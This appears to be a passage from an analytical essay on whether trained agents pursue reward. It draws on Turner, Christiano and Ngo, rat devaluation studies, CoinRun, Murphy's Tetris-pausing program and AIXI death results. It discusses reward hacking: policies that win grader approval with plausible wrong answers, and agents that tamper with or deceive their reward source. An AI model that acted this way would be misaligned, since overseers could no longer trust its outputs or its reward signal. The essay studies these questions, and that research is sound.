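Turner's argument is weaker for programs that search over predicted reward when they act. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise reward, would pursue it. He suspects that whether other agents would do so depends on how much of their computation consists of such search.

Policies that do not search may still contain estimates of reward. Many policy-gradient programs train a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and use its prediction as the baseline. In the two-action example, the critic would begin by predicting 9. If the critic is a separate network, the experimenters can delete it after training and the policy will act exactly as before. In some designs the critic and the policy share layers, which makes information about expected reward available to the policy. That makes reward-seeking more feasible, but an observer would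 still have to show that the policy uses this information when it chooses an action.

Turner's argument is harder to extend to value-based methods such as deep Q-learning, which fall outside the policy-gradient setting. These methods train a network to predict the return of each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. An agent that predicted 10 for looping and 8 for racing would loop because of those predictions. If the experimenters froze the network and set all rewards to zero, the agent would keep looping, since its predictions would still be 10 and 8. Cohen's warning about agents that no longer see their reward therefore applies. The agent's choice depends on expected reward, so continuing to loop would not show that it is indifferent to reward.

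Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that training still selects for reward. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, and gradient descent will tend to find it. In a later discussion, he said that doing the task leads people to think the AI did it, which leads to high reward. Because human judgements are imperfect, training will include cases in which people are wrong about whether the AI did the task, and in those cases an agent that cares only about the task will earn less reward.

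Suppose a grader marks 100 coding problems, and a policy that tries to solve every problem succeeds on 90. On 5 of the other 10, the grader would accept a wrong answer that looked right. A policy that aims at the grader's approval can score 95, so training favours it over the honest one. But a policy without that aim would also score 95 if it had merely picked up a habit of writing plausible answers to those 5 kinds of problem. Christiano conceded something close to this, writing that optimising reward does not do much better than "various soups of heuristics". He considered reward-seeking a natural hypothesis and gave it roughly even odds.

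Christiano's argument implies that training was unlikely to produce a boat agent whose main aim was to finish the race, since that aim would have cost it points. But the argument gives no reason to think the agent wanted reward rather than to hit the targets, since an agent that wanted to hit targets would have scored just as well.

Training on many tasks may favour seeking reward over pursuing the targets in one game. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes agents that seek reward in a broader category it calls "fitness-seekers". Its *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies in every context, because more circumstances reinforce it. If an agent trains on ten games, a signal for "this will be rewarded" can be active in all ten, while a signal for targets is active only in the boat race. The first signal can then receive ten times as many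 updates.

Turner himself raised this possibility in 2022, with mazes and sonnets as examples. He answered that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. He is right about which policies score well, but his own argument depends on what training strengthens, and he does not address how often it strengthens each signal.

Richard Ngo, who wrote *AGI safety from first principles*, thought Turner had a real insight but stated it "far too strongly". Turner had written that any reasoning based on the premise that agents optimise reward was suspect until it had other support. Ngo replied that Turner was assuming people used the premise in the mistaken way, and that many of their arguments could survive being stated more carefully. He also thought that better reward functions remained one of the few good ways to shape what an agent wants. Turner answered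 that he did not know how changing the reward function would affect what goes on inside the network. He added that people who told him the point was obvious often went on to make the same mistake.

Elsewhere, Ngo said that he did not go as far as Turner. He took reward-seeking seriously because training reinforces policies for getting high reward, but he expected reward to be a hard goal to learn because a policy typically doesn't observe its reward during an episode. He compared this with how people come to care about their children more easily than about their genes. Christiano replied that models will understand the concept of reward while they are training, whereas humans did not understand genes while they were evolving. Turner's concession about pretraining moves him closer to Christiano on this point.

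Part of the disagreement is about wording. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), thought that paper already contained Turner's basic point. He asked what difference it makes to call the reward function an objective if everyone agrees that it affects behaviour only through updates. Another commenter proposed distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the policy's target and avoiding "the agent's target", which could mean either. In the two-action example, the algorithm's updates raise the expected return on average, so reward is the algorithm's target, but whether it is also the policy's target is in dispute.

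Writers still use the older language of policies maximizing reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) contains the sentence "The policy is maximizing reward, as we are training it to do". Reward here means the combined output of a program that checks answers, a reward model and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The author objects that this combined reward is still not the one the designers want. That objection would be just as sound if "maximizing" described only what training does to the policy, so the sentence does not support (d), an aim at reward itself.

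### What the view implies for an agent that loops

If a policy was trained as Turner describes, its training history is enough to explain why it loops. Looping earned more than the baseline, so updates made it more likely. If the experimenters freeze the policy and then add a reward for finishing, its behavior won't change unless it can observe the change in reward and has learned to respond to such information. If training resumed, the new reward would start to affect updates once the agent had finished a race, because no earlier return would include it.

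Turner's argument allows that a looping agent may either aim at the targets or just have a habit of turning, so it does not show that looping agents have only habits. The view therefore makes no single prediction about what would happen if the designers moved the targets.

This view also leaves open the possibility that a particular looping agent seeks reward. Its network would have to form predictions about reward and act on them, and training would have to strengthen this more than the alternatives. Turner gives a reason to think this unlikely in a network that starts with random weights and learns a single game. That reason is much weaker for a language model trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

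## The view that behaviour alone cannot decide, and the tests that could

On the third view, watching an agent pause, loop or quit can't show what it is pursuing, because each behaviour fits several aims and also fits an agent with no aim. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the agent's situation, or its beliefs about that situation, so that the explanations predict different behaviour.

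Psychologists faced this problem when studying rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and expect pressing to bring it, or it may press because training has tied pressing to the sight of the lever. Both kinds of rat keep pressing as long as nothing changes.

### Making the food unattractive

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They next gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the free food. They then let the rats press the lever again, without delivering any food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the lever food pressed less than the control group.

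The control group had also acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong. The difference therefore came from which food the rats disliked. Withholding food during the test also mattered, because if pressing had still delivered the food, a rat with only a habit could have learned at the lever that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without food, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

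Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and they call pressing goal-directed if it falls after devaluation and habitual if it doesn't. The review *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams created the aversion with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Rats that had trained little beyond learning the task pressed less afterwards. Rats trained for much longer may keep pressing for a food they now dislike. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) cites Adams's work as part of the evidence.

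Long training doesn't always have that effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats had at least 100 sessions of pressing a lever for alcohol, and they still pressed less when the experimenters gave them alcohol beforehand. So the amount of training is a poor guide to whether an animal has a habit, and the same caution applies to a game-playing policy trained for millions of steps.

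Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained the two kinds of pressing as two ways of working out which action is best. In the simplest version of the task, pressing the lever delivers a pellet, and the rat must then enter the food magazine to get it. One method, tree search, follows these steps from pressing to eating and gives the food a value of 1. If the food loses its value, the 1 becomes 0, and the next search gives pressing a value of 0 too.

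The other method, caching, stores a single number for each action, such as 1 for pressing the lever. That number doesn't refer to pellets, so when pellets lose their value, the number stays at 1 until new experience changes it.

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses both tree search and caching, and relies on whichever gives the more certain estimates. Early in training this is tree search, because one new experience immediately affects its estimates for every action, whereas caching passes values back only gradually. Later, caching can be more certain for actions several steps from the food, because each step of a search adds some error. This fits the finding that lever pressing can become habitual while entering the magazine, which is closer to the food, stays goal-directed. It also fits experiments with two actions and two foods, in which rats remained sensitive to devaluation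 even after long training. The rats' experience in these experiments was spread more thinly, which makes caching less reliable to a greater degree than tree search.

A planner such as Murphy's Tetris program uses tree search, and a deep Q-learning agent uses caching. The word "habit" can mislead outside psychology, because the Q-learning agent picks actions by their expected reward but would behave like a habitual rat in a devaluation test.

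### Five explanations and four changes

Devaluation is harder to interpret in artificial agents. Illness changes what the rat wants, but changing the reward in a game may not change anything the agent wants, because the agent may never have wanted reward. A rat that keeps pressing for a food it now dislikes is probably acting from habit, whereas a robot that keeps collecting coins after they no longer earn reward may want the coins themselves.

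So one change is not enough. Suppose that five robots all step back and forth over the coin on square 2 of the corridor, for different reasons:

- The first searches over a score. It runs a copy of the game to the end of the episode and makes the first move of the best sequence.
- The second has learned value estimates. A network with fixed weights predicts the return of each move, and the robot makes the move with the highest prediction.
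- The third has a fixed habit of going right on square 1 and left on square 2.
- The fourth aims at the coin, which is a proxy for reward.
- The fifth aims at the reward signal.

The experimenters then try four changes, one at a time. They switch off the coin's reward but leave the coin in place. They remove the exploit by taking away both the coin and its reward. They separate proxy and reward by moving the coin to square 4, where it gives no points, while square 2 still gives 1 point. Finally, they offer reward without the task by giving 2 points for every step the robot spends waiting. All other rewards stay the same, so the door always gives 10 points. The table covers only the first 30 steps, because a robot that can count would leave for the door near the end anyway.

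| What drives the robot | Coin stops paying | Coin removed | Coin moves, reward stays | Waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the score | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Stays around square 2 | Waits |
| Learned value estimates | Keeps circling | Keeps circling or stops | Square 2 or square 4 | Keeps circling |
| Fixed habit | Keeps circling | Keeps circling | Keeps circling | Keeps circling |
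| Aim at the coin | Keeps circling | Stops circling | Goes to square 4 | Keeps circling |
| Aim at reward | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Stays around square 2 | Waits |

The rows for search and for an aim at reward assume that the robot knows about the change and takes the sooner of two equal gains. Once the coin gives no points, the door is the only source of points left, so both robots walk to it. When waiting earns points, a robot that waits for all 40 steps collects 80 points, compared with 29 for the best plan that uses the coin and the door.

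These two rows are identical because an agent that chooses moves by the reward it expects from them is, by definition, seeking reward. We can distinguish a planner from other kinds of reward-seeker by reading its code, but not from the table. If its designers had programmed it to count coins instead of reward, it would belong in the row for an aim at the coin.

The robot with value estimates is the hardest to classify. Its network may have tied high predictions to square 2 or to the sight of the coin. In the first case, it behaves exactly like the robot with a habit, and in the second like the robot that wants coins. Moving things around in the corridor won't distinguish it from the robot it behaves like, but an experimenter could edit the network's prediction for going left on square 2 and see whether the robot still went left.

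The entry for a habit when the coin is gone depends on what triggers the habit. A habit triggered by the squares persists, but one triggered by the sight of the coin would stop, so it would look like an aim at the coin, at least until the experimenters moved the coin somewhere that required different moves.

If the experimenters move the coin but not the reward, the coin-seeker follows the coin, while the reward-seeker and the robot with a habit both stay where they were. To distinguish those two, the experimenters need the test in which the coin stops giving reward or the one in which waiting is rewarded. A reward-seeker that wrongly believed that coins still gave reward would go to square 4 and look like a coin-seeker.

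The offer of reward for waiting is needed because circling, which brings reward without the designers' task, also brings coins. The offer has to leave out the coin as well as the door, or a robot that wants coins will accept it.

A switch in behaviour also needs a control, because a robot might stop circling when something unfamiliar disrupts its network. Adams and Dickinson's free food suggests giving a second robot equally surprising but irrelevant news, such as that stepping onto square 3 no longer makes a sound. If that robot also stops circling, the lost reward does not explain the change. None of the four changes shows whether a reward-seeker also cares about later episodes. Testing that requires something like the lever on square 1.

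### When the agent cannot find out

Cohen's warning about agents that no longer observe their reward applies to all four changes. A policy with fixed weights and no reward as input will keep circling and fail the test, either because no part of the network responds to expected reward or because some part does but its estimate is out of date.

Research on people has run into the same ambiguity. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to produce habits by overtraining. Other researchers, using a similar task, found that even after a single day of training, many participants kept pressing a key for a food they had just eaten their fill of, and concluded that the task produced habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later.

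They therefore replaced food with money and made one of the two outcomes a loss. They analysed 107 students, some of whom trained for one day and others for three. The extra training made no difference to how habitual the students' behaviour looked, and most students behaved as if they were pursuing the money. Habit-like pressing was more common where the devaluation had been less effective, and an unplanned analysis linked it to misunderstanding the instructions. Data from two of the earlier studies showed the same link between habit-like pressing and ineffective devaluation. These correlations don't prove that every apparent habit was a failed devaluation. But if a person who has misread the instructions can look habitual, so can a policy that never learned that the reward had changed.

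Designers could fix this by giving the policy its reward as an input and training it in games where different things earn reward at different times, much as Gwern did with two buttons. But this training would produce a different agent. If it switched when the source of reward changed, that would show that such agents can seek reward, but not that the original one did. To test a finished policy, an experimenter would have to find a prediction of reward inside the network and alter it. If the network contains no such prediction, the policy is not a reward-seeker in the strict sense, because it has no expectation of reward to guide its choices. Language models are easier to test, because experimenters can change what a model believes about its grader.

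### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The best-known attempt to separate a proxy from reward is the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It trained agents on automatically generated levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was moved, the agents still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and kept running to the right.

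An agent that ignores the coin may still bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agents picked up the coin somewhat more often than this estimate. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar gap in a later experiment, in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The standard agent might have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Neither result suggests that the agents were looking for the coin.

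A reward-seeker with an outdated expectation would also have run right, but a further experiment partly addresses this problem. Langosco and colleagues compared the rewards that the agents' critic predicted for 950 images and found much higher predictions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed those predictions should have stayed there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

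So the policy was not going where the critic's prediction of reward was highest. This is better evidence against reward-seeking than the moved-coin result, because it doesn't depend on the agent learning where the reward had gone. It isn't conclusive, because the policy could contain an expectation of reward that the critic doesn't reflect, and because a wall that the agent can walk through is a strange situation for the network.

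Another experiment kept the source of reward the same in training and testing. In mazes with keys and chests, the agent got reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys brought no reward, and the delay lowered the discounted return. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed on screen as its inventory. A reward-seeker that knew reward came from chests would not do this, although one that had mistaken keys for the source of reward might.

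What an agent learns to pursue can depend on small details of training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agents ran past it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. A result from one agent may therefore not hold for another, even in the same game.

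Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure whether a policy had a goal. They compared how well two kinds of explanation predicted a policy's path through a small grid. In one kind, the policy was heading for some square, and in the other, it followed an arbitrary rule. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. This method can distinguish some goals from some habits without looking inside the network. However, every candidate goal was a square on the grid, so the method could not have identified reward itself as a goal.

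### Whether adapting through retraining counts

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the idea behind these tests to define agents, roughly, as systems which "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way". A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a purpose-built plug, but it isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

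Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If the experimenters change the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that knows about the change and is acting to get the cheese will then go left.

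Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that the agent can take into account from changes made after its policy is fixed. Only the first kind can reveal an agent, which makes a thermostat a borderline case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working the same way, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

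They treat trained policies the same way. A policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent under their definition, but the training process that produced it is, because training in a different game would have led to a different policy. They consider this an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Whether retraining should count depends on the question. Someone who wants to predict what a laboratory's next boat-racing program will do should count it, because training will adapt the program to whatever reward the designers choose. But if retraining counts, every successful training process pursues reward, even one that produces only habits. This is the same as meaning (b), selection by the training process. The claim about pausing and looping is about the running agent, so retraining should not count there.

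A habit is harder to tell from an aim in an agent that keeps learning while in use. If it stops circling after 10,000 unrewarded circuits, ordinary updates may have weakened a habit. The rats' behaviour suggests a criterion, since they pressed less without having learned at the lever that pressing was no longer worthwhile. A learning agent's switch to a new behaviour is evidence of an aim if it comes before any rewarded practice of that behaviour.

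*Discovering Agents* also describes a test for what an agent values for its own sake. To test whether the mouse values its position, for example, the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse wanted to be on a square only for the cheese, it will then stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is. The same test works in the corridor. The experimenters cut the connection between coins and reward, make sure the robot knows, and then move the coin. If the robot still follows the coin, it values the coin for its own sake, which is aim (c); otherwise, it wanted the coin only for the reward.

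*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the definition for depending on how the modeller represents the situation. Two versions of essentially the same model can differ on whether they contain an agent because only one includes extra variables for how its parts work. The paper offers a graded measure instead. It makes sense to measure reward-seeking by degree too, since an agent may adapt to some changes in reward and not others. Gwern's network, for instance, followed the reward from one button to the other but would not have adapted if neither button gave a reward.

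### Turner's criteria

Turner's definition of a reward optimiser is close to a test, because it depends on whether an agent chooses reward without the task or the task without reward. In the corridor, the experimenters could stop rewarding the robot for reaching the door, start rewarding it for waiting, and see which it chose.

In his 2025 essay, Turner used the definition to make a public prediction and stated what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning chooses reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time, across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on demonstrations of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever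 assigns the reward, and not just find an unintended way to complete the task.

The 70 percent condition would be too weak if it applied to a single game. A boat that circles out of habit might choose the targets over an unrewarded finish every time. Requiring diverse tasks solves this problem, because one habit is unlikely to bring reward in all of them. It also means that no agent trained on one game could meet the criterion, whatever it was aiming at.

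The condition about standard training is reasonable for Turner's purpose of predicting what such training produces by itself, but it is irrelevant to what an agent is aiming at. A language model that learned to pursue reward from examples its developers trained it on would still be a reward-seeker.

A test for reward-seeking is too strict if it requires the agent to try to influence the signal. A robot that gives up the door and the coin to wait for 2 points a step meets Turner's definition, but it fails his published criterion because waiting for points doesn't interfere with how the game assigns them. His prediction could therefore come true even if many agents sought reward by legitimate means. However, tampering is easier to recognise than a motive, which may be a good reason to include it in a public bet.

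A test of reward-seeking could drop the tampering condition and keep the range of tasks. The experimenters would offer reward from sources absent from training, make sure the agent knew about them, and see whether it switched to them before it received any reward for doing so. They would still need Turner's choice between reward and the task. Without that choice, an agent that treats reward only as a sign of what people want would switch as readily as one that wants the reward itself.

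## When a program searches over a score: the Tetris pause

Retellings of Murphy's 2013 Tetris program often distort what it did. The program was guided by a recording of Murphy playing each game, and he developed and tuned it on Super Mario Bros. One popular version, Cracked's *Tetris*, says that the program "concluded" that pausing was the best move, and wrongly says that it had done well at Super Mario Bros. "with no guidance". The pause Murphy reports came in the program's first run at Tetris, in which it reached the end of the game only in simulations, so it had not learned to pause by losing and receiving a low reward.

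### Inferring a score from a recording

The Nintendo Entertainment System has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, which store values such as Mario's position, his remaining lives and the score. Murphy's first program reads these bytes at each frame of the recording, about 60 times a second, and ignores the picture and the sound. Murphy designed it on the assumption that winning always means some value goes up.

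A single byte is often not enough to track progress. In Super Mario Bros., World 2-1 comes after World 1-4, so the second number falls even though the player has advanced. The program therefore compares several bytes in order, the way words are alphabetized letter by letter. World 2-1 ranks above World 1-4 because its first number is higher, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are the same.

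The program looks for lists of memory locations whose value, compared in this way, never falls during some part of the recording. It takes some lists from the whole recording, some from each tenth of it and some from widely spaced frames. It then weights each list by how much its value rose between the start and the end of the recording, and ignores any whose value fell. The weighted lists serve as the score.

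The same program also cuts Murphy's button presses into pieces of 10 frames. The more often a piece occurs in the recording, the more often the game-playing program tries it. Murphy had to press the start button to get through the Tetris menus, so some of the pieces included that button, which also pauses the game during play.

### Choosing the next ten frames

A second program plays the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console. The emulator can save and restore the exact state of a game, so the program can try a sequence of button presses, read the resulting memory and go back.

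The program keeps 40 candidate futures. Each is a sequence of button presses lasting 50 to 800 frames, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds. It then repeats four steps:

1. It cuts the first 10 frames off each future and treats them as a candidate for the next move.
2. It runs each candidate followed by each of the 40 futures, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start. With 40 candidates, this takes 1,600 simulated runs.
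3. It commits to the candidate with the best total, counting only the futures in which the score went up.
4. It drops the 5 futures that did worst, replaces 7 other poor ones with altered copies of the best, and extends any that have become too short with more pieces of Murphy's play.

A candidate's total in step 3 can't be negative, because a future in which the score falls adds nothing to it. Falls do count in step 4, where the program adds up each future's gains and losses across all the candidates.

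All this simulation is slow. Murphy's computer needed about an hour to produce 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds of play.

### How a pause can win

The program played Tetris badly. It never completed a line, and Murphy judged its placement of pieces worse than random. He suggested this was because the game gives a few points for each piece placed, so dropping pieces quickly looked like progress. The program paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it.

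An example with invented numbers shows how the search could lead to the pause. Suppose the next piece will end the game wherever the program places it. A future gains 2 points if the game is still running or paused when the future ends, because some counters in memory have risen. It loses 10 points if the game ends first.

If the program plays on, 36 of the 40 futures reach the end of the game and add nothing to the total. The other 4 stop before then and add 2 each, which makes 8. Suppose that if the program pauses, it never presses start again in 30 of the futures, and these add 2 each. In the other 10 it resumes the game and loses, which adds nothing, so pausing scores 60 against 8 for playing on.

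Step 4 then helps keep the game paused. Futures that press start again do badly with nearly every candidate, so the program soon discards them. As they disappear, fewer candidates for the next move contain the start button.

The online list *Specification Gaming Examples* says that the program paused Tetris "to avoid losing". That describes the effect fairly, but the program has no concept of losing. The end of the game affects its choice of move only by changing bytes in memory, and it scores a future that ends in defeat the same as one in which none of the byte values it tracks rise.

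The explanation requires that the copied inputs include the start button, that futures be long enough to reach the end of the game, and that something in memory keep rising during a pause. Murphy establishes the first. He inferred the second from a small improvement in play as the screen filled, which he thought was "probably" because some futures now included the end of the game. This is plausible, since a future that stops too early doesn't include the loss. He notes that in Super Mario Bros., memory hardly changes after Mario dies until the game sends him back, so futures have to last longer than that delay.

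The evidence for the third is indirect. Murphy's graph of the orderings learned from Tetris includes some that rise perfectly smoothly, which he took to be frame counters. While developing the program, he also saw that its futures sometimes came to consist entirely of pressing nothing. He attributed this to frame counters and to a value that tracks the position in the music, both of which make waiting look like progress. But when he suggested that such values keep rising during a pause, he was discussing a different game, Bubble Bobble.

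Murphy did not test the explanation by removing one component at a time. If he had removed every ordering that contained a counter and the program had still paused, rising counters could not have caused the pause. In the invented example, a pause in which nothing rose would score 0, and the program would keep playing and lose.

### The pause in Bubble Bobble

In Bubble Bobble, a dinosaur called Bub traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. The program was on Bub's last life and in trouble when it paused the game for about a thousand frames. It then resumed and quickly killed three monsters.

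The pause gave the program more time to search. It went through about 100 rounds of its four steps while the game stood still. At 12 replacements a round, it would have tried about 1,200 new or altered futures, which would take about an hour at its usual speed. The pause also changed the timing of the futures the program kept. Each round used 10 frames of button presses while the monsters stood still, so a jump that would have come too late could now come at the right moment. Eventually the program found a future that resumed the game and scored better than staying paused.

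Murphy describes the pause as a way of going through futures until a good one appears. He suggests letting the program skip a turn and keep searching, which would give it the same benefit without pressing the start button.

With the same procedure, pausing led to better play in Bubble Bobble but only put off the end in Tetris. This is probably because Bub could still escape if the program found the right buttons, whereas no search could have found a way out once the next Tetris piece was bound to end the game. People who each saw only one of the games might call the program patient in Bubble Bobble and say it had given up in Tetris, but these descriptions don't require any difference in what it was pursuing.

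The program also let its character die when dying had little downside. Early in Bubble Bobble it wasted lives, apparently because dying was a quick way to return Bub to his starting corner. In Super Mario Bros. it finished World 1-2 and immediately jumped into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy believed this was the best future the program had found, because dying set Mario back by only one screen and the score did not include his remaining lives.

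### What Murphy's program pursues

We know the program pursues its score because it is built to check the score before every move. The pause alone would not have shown this, since a program with a fixed rule to press start whenever the stack of pieces neared the top would also have paused.

The program considers only the points it could score within the futures it searches, which are limited to 800 frames. In Pac-Man, it ended up so far from the last 13 dots that none of those futures came near them. With nothing else to gain, it ran into the ghosts and died. The 800-frame limit is a setting of the search and need not match the length of an episode.

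Calling this score a reward would be misleading, however, because no training process rewarded the program for how it played. The score is a guess at progress, based on which bytes tended to rise while Murphy was playing. Frame counters rise in any game, so the score can count them as progress just as it counts points. When the program gained from a counter during a pause, it was following its score exactly, but the score was measuring progress incorrectly.

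One part of the program resembles learning from reward. As it plays, it raises the weight of a short button sequence that seems to have led to progress and lowers the weight of one that seems to have led to a setback. This is how "press no buttons" sometimes filled all the futures. Murphy responded by limiting the weights and keeping some futures that ignored them. But the weights affect only which sequences the program tries, and it still compares their scores before choosing one.

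The Tetris pause is therefore good evidence that a search will exploit a flawed score. We can infer little from it about policies trained on reward, which need not use any score when they act, although some trained networks may do a kind of planning internally.

### Searching over predicted reward

Murphy's program had an exact copy of the game to search in. Other planners have to learn how their environment behaves and which actions bring reward. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without access to their rules.

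MuZero's network turns the board or screen into an internal state. For each candidate action, it predicts the next internal state and the reward. It also estimates how much reward would follow from there and which moves are worth trying. Before each move, a search builds a tree of simulated moves, adds the predicted rewards along each branch to the estimate at its end, and favours the move that scores best.

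This kind of planner can act on outdated predictions, like the corridor robot with learned value estimates. If the designers switched off the coin's reward without retraining the network, the planner would still predict 1 point for the coin and keep circling.

Errors in its own predictions can also mislead such a planner. Suppose that three routes each earn 10 points, but the network predicts 9, 10 and 14. The planner takes the third route and gets 10. The more routes it compares, the more likely it is to find one that the network badly overrates. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a report of planners that choose unrealistic plans because these pass through the parts of the environment their models predict worst.

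In another case on the list, which looks much like the Tetris pause, a reimplementation of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo passes forever if the rules allow it. AlphaGo combines search with trained networks, so the passing could come from either, and the list's one-line description isn't enough to tell which.

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, also learns a model of its environment, but it uses the model to train a policy on imagined sequences of events. When Dreamer acts, the policy picks an action directly, without searching. Predicted reward shapes the policy during training, but the policy does not need it to pick actions afterwards.

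A policy trained inside a learned model can also exploit the model's errors. The list quotes Ha and Schmidhuber's report of an agent trained in a learned version of a shooting game. The agent found movements that stopped the monsters from ever firing. These movements worked because of a flaw in the learned game, and the agent could have picked them up as a habit without predicting reward.

### An ideal planner that can die

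Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent Marcus Hutter described in a 2000 paper, would pursue reward. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total discounted reward. No real computer could carry out the full calculation.

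Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, used a quirk of this calculation to study how such an agent would treat its own death. Some of the programs that AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next inputs can therefore add up to less than 1. If it assigns 0.6 to one input and 0.3 to the only other, then 0.1 is missing.

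Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will receive no further input and take no further action. They proved that an agent that maximises reward gives death the same value as being stuck forever in a state with zero reward.

Most of their results about seeking or avoiding death concern a simpler agent, AIμ, which knows from the start how its environment works. Suppose AIμ can stay alive and receive a reward of 0.5 at every step, or take an action that kills it. Death is worth 0, so it stays alive. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive brings −0.5 at every step while death is still worth 0, so AIμ takes the fatal action.

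The subtraction affects whether AIμ stays alive because death has no reward for the designers to lower. If they instead made death a state in the environment with a reward of 0, and lowered that reward to −1 along with the others, AIμ would stay alive.

Martin and colleagues proved both results in general. If no reward is below zero and some action offers more than zero, AIμ avoids any action that means certain, immediate death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

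The same effect appears when death is only a risk. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a dangerous one has an even chance of killing the agent and gives 2 if it survives. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is then worth 1, and always choosing the dangerous one 2/3. If the designers lowered both rewards by 3, to −2 and −1, the safe policy would be worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent would take the risk.

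A constant penalty per step had a similar effect on the robots in the corridor, but the designers had to train a new robot for each penalty. AIμ changes its behaviour without any training, because its choice depends directly on the reward it expects. The trained robots provided no evidence of this kind, although for AIμ it comes from the agent's definition and not from an experiment.

AIXI is more complicated because it has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can learn only from steps it survives. Suppose its environment has a 10 percent chance of killing it at each step, and AIXI initially assigns equal probability to this environment and to an otherwise identical safe one. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9, so after 20 steps AIXI rates the safe environment as about eight times as likely, although it is actually in the dangerous one.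 Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying eventually falls towards zero along the path it actually takes. It can still assign a high probability of death to an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

These results depend on treating the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide. They suggest that the missing probability could instead represent ignorance, since a program that stops making predictions leaves open what will happen next. One cautious approach to ignorance is to assume the worst. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst that can follow is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. If they lie between −1 and 0, the worst is −1 at every step, so an agent that assumed this would not take the action that AIμ took when staying alive brought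 −0.5 a step. Whether negative rewards lead the agent to seek death therefore depends on how it interprets the missing probability as well as how it plans.

Martin and colleagues also tentatively proposed using the effect as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards might destroy itself as soon as it was capable of doing so, before it could threaten people. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and warned that agents people can build may behave differently from these ideal ones.

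### Where "it pursues reward" is literally true

A planner literally pursues reward only if its search adds up reward, or its own predictions of reward, and the result determines what the planner does.

| System | What it adds up | Does a search choose the action? | Does it literally pursue reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's program | Changes in memory that resemble progress | Yes | No, it pursues an inferred score |
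| Planner in the corridor | Reward in a copy of the game | Yes | Yes |
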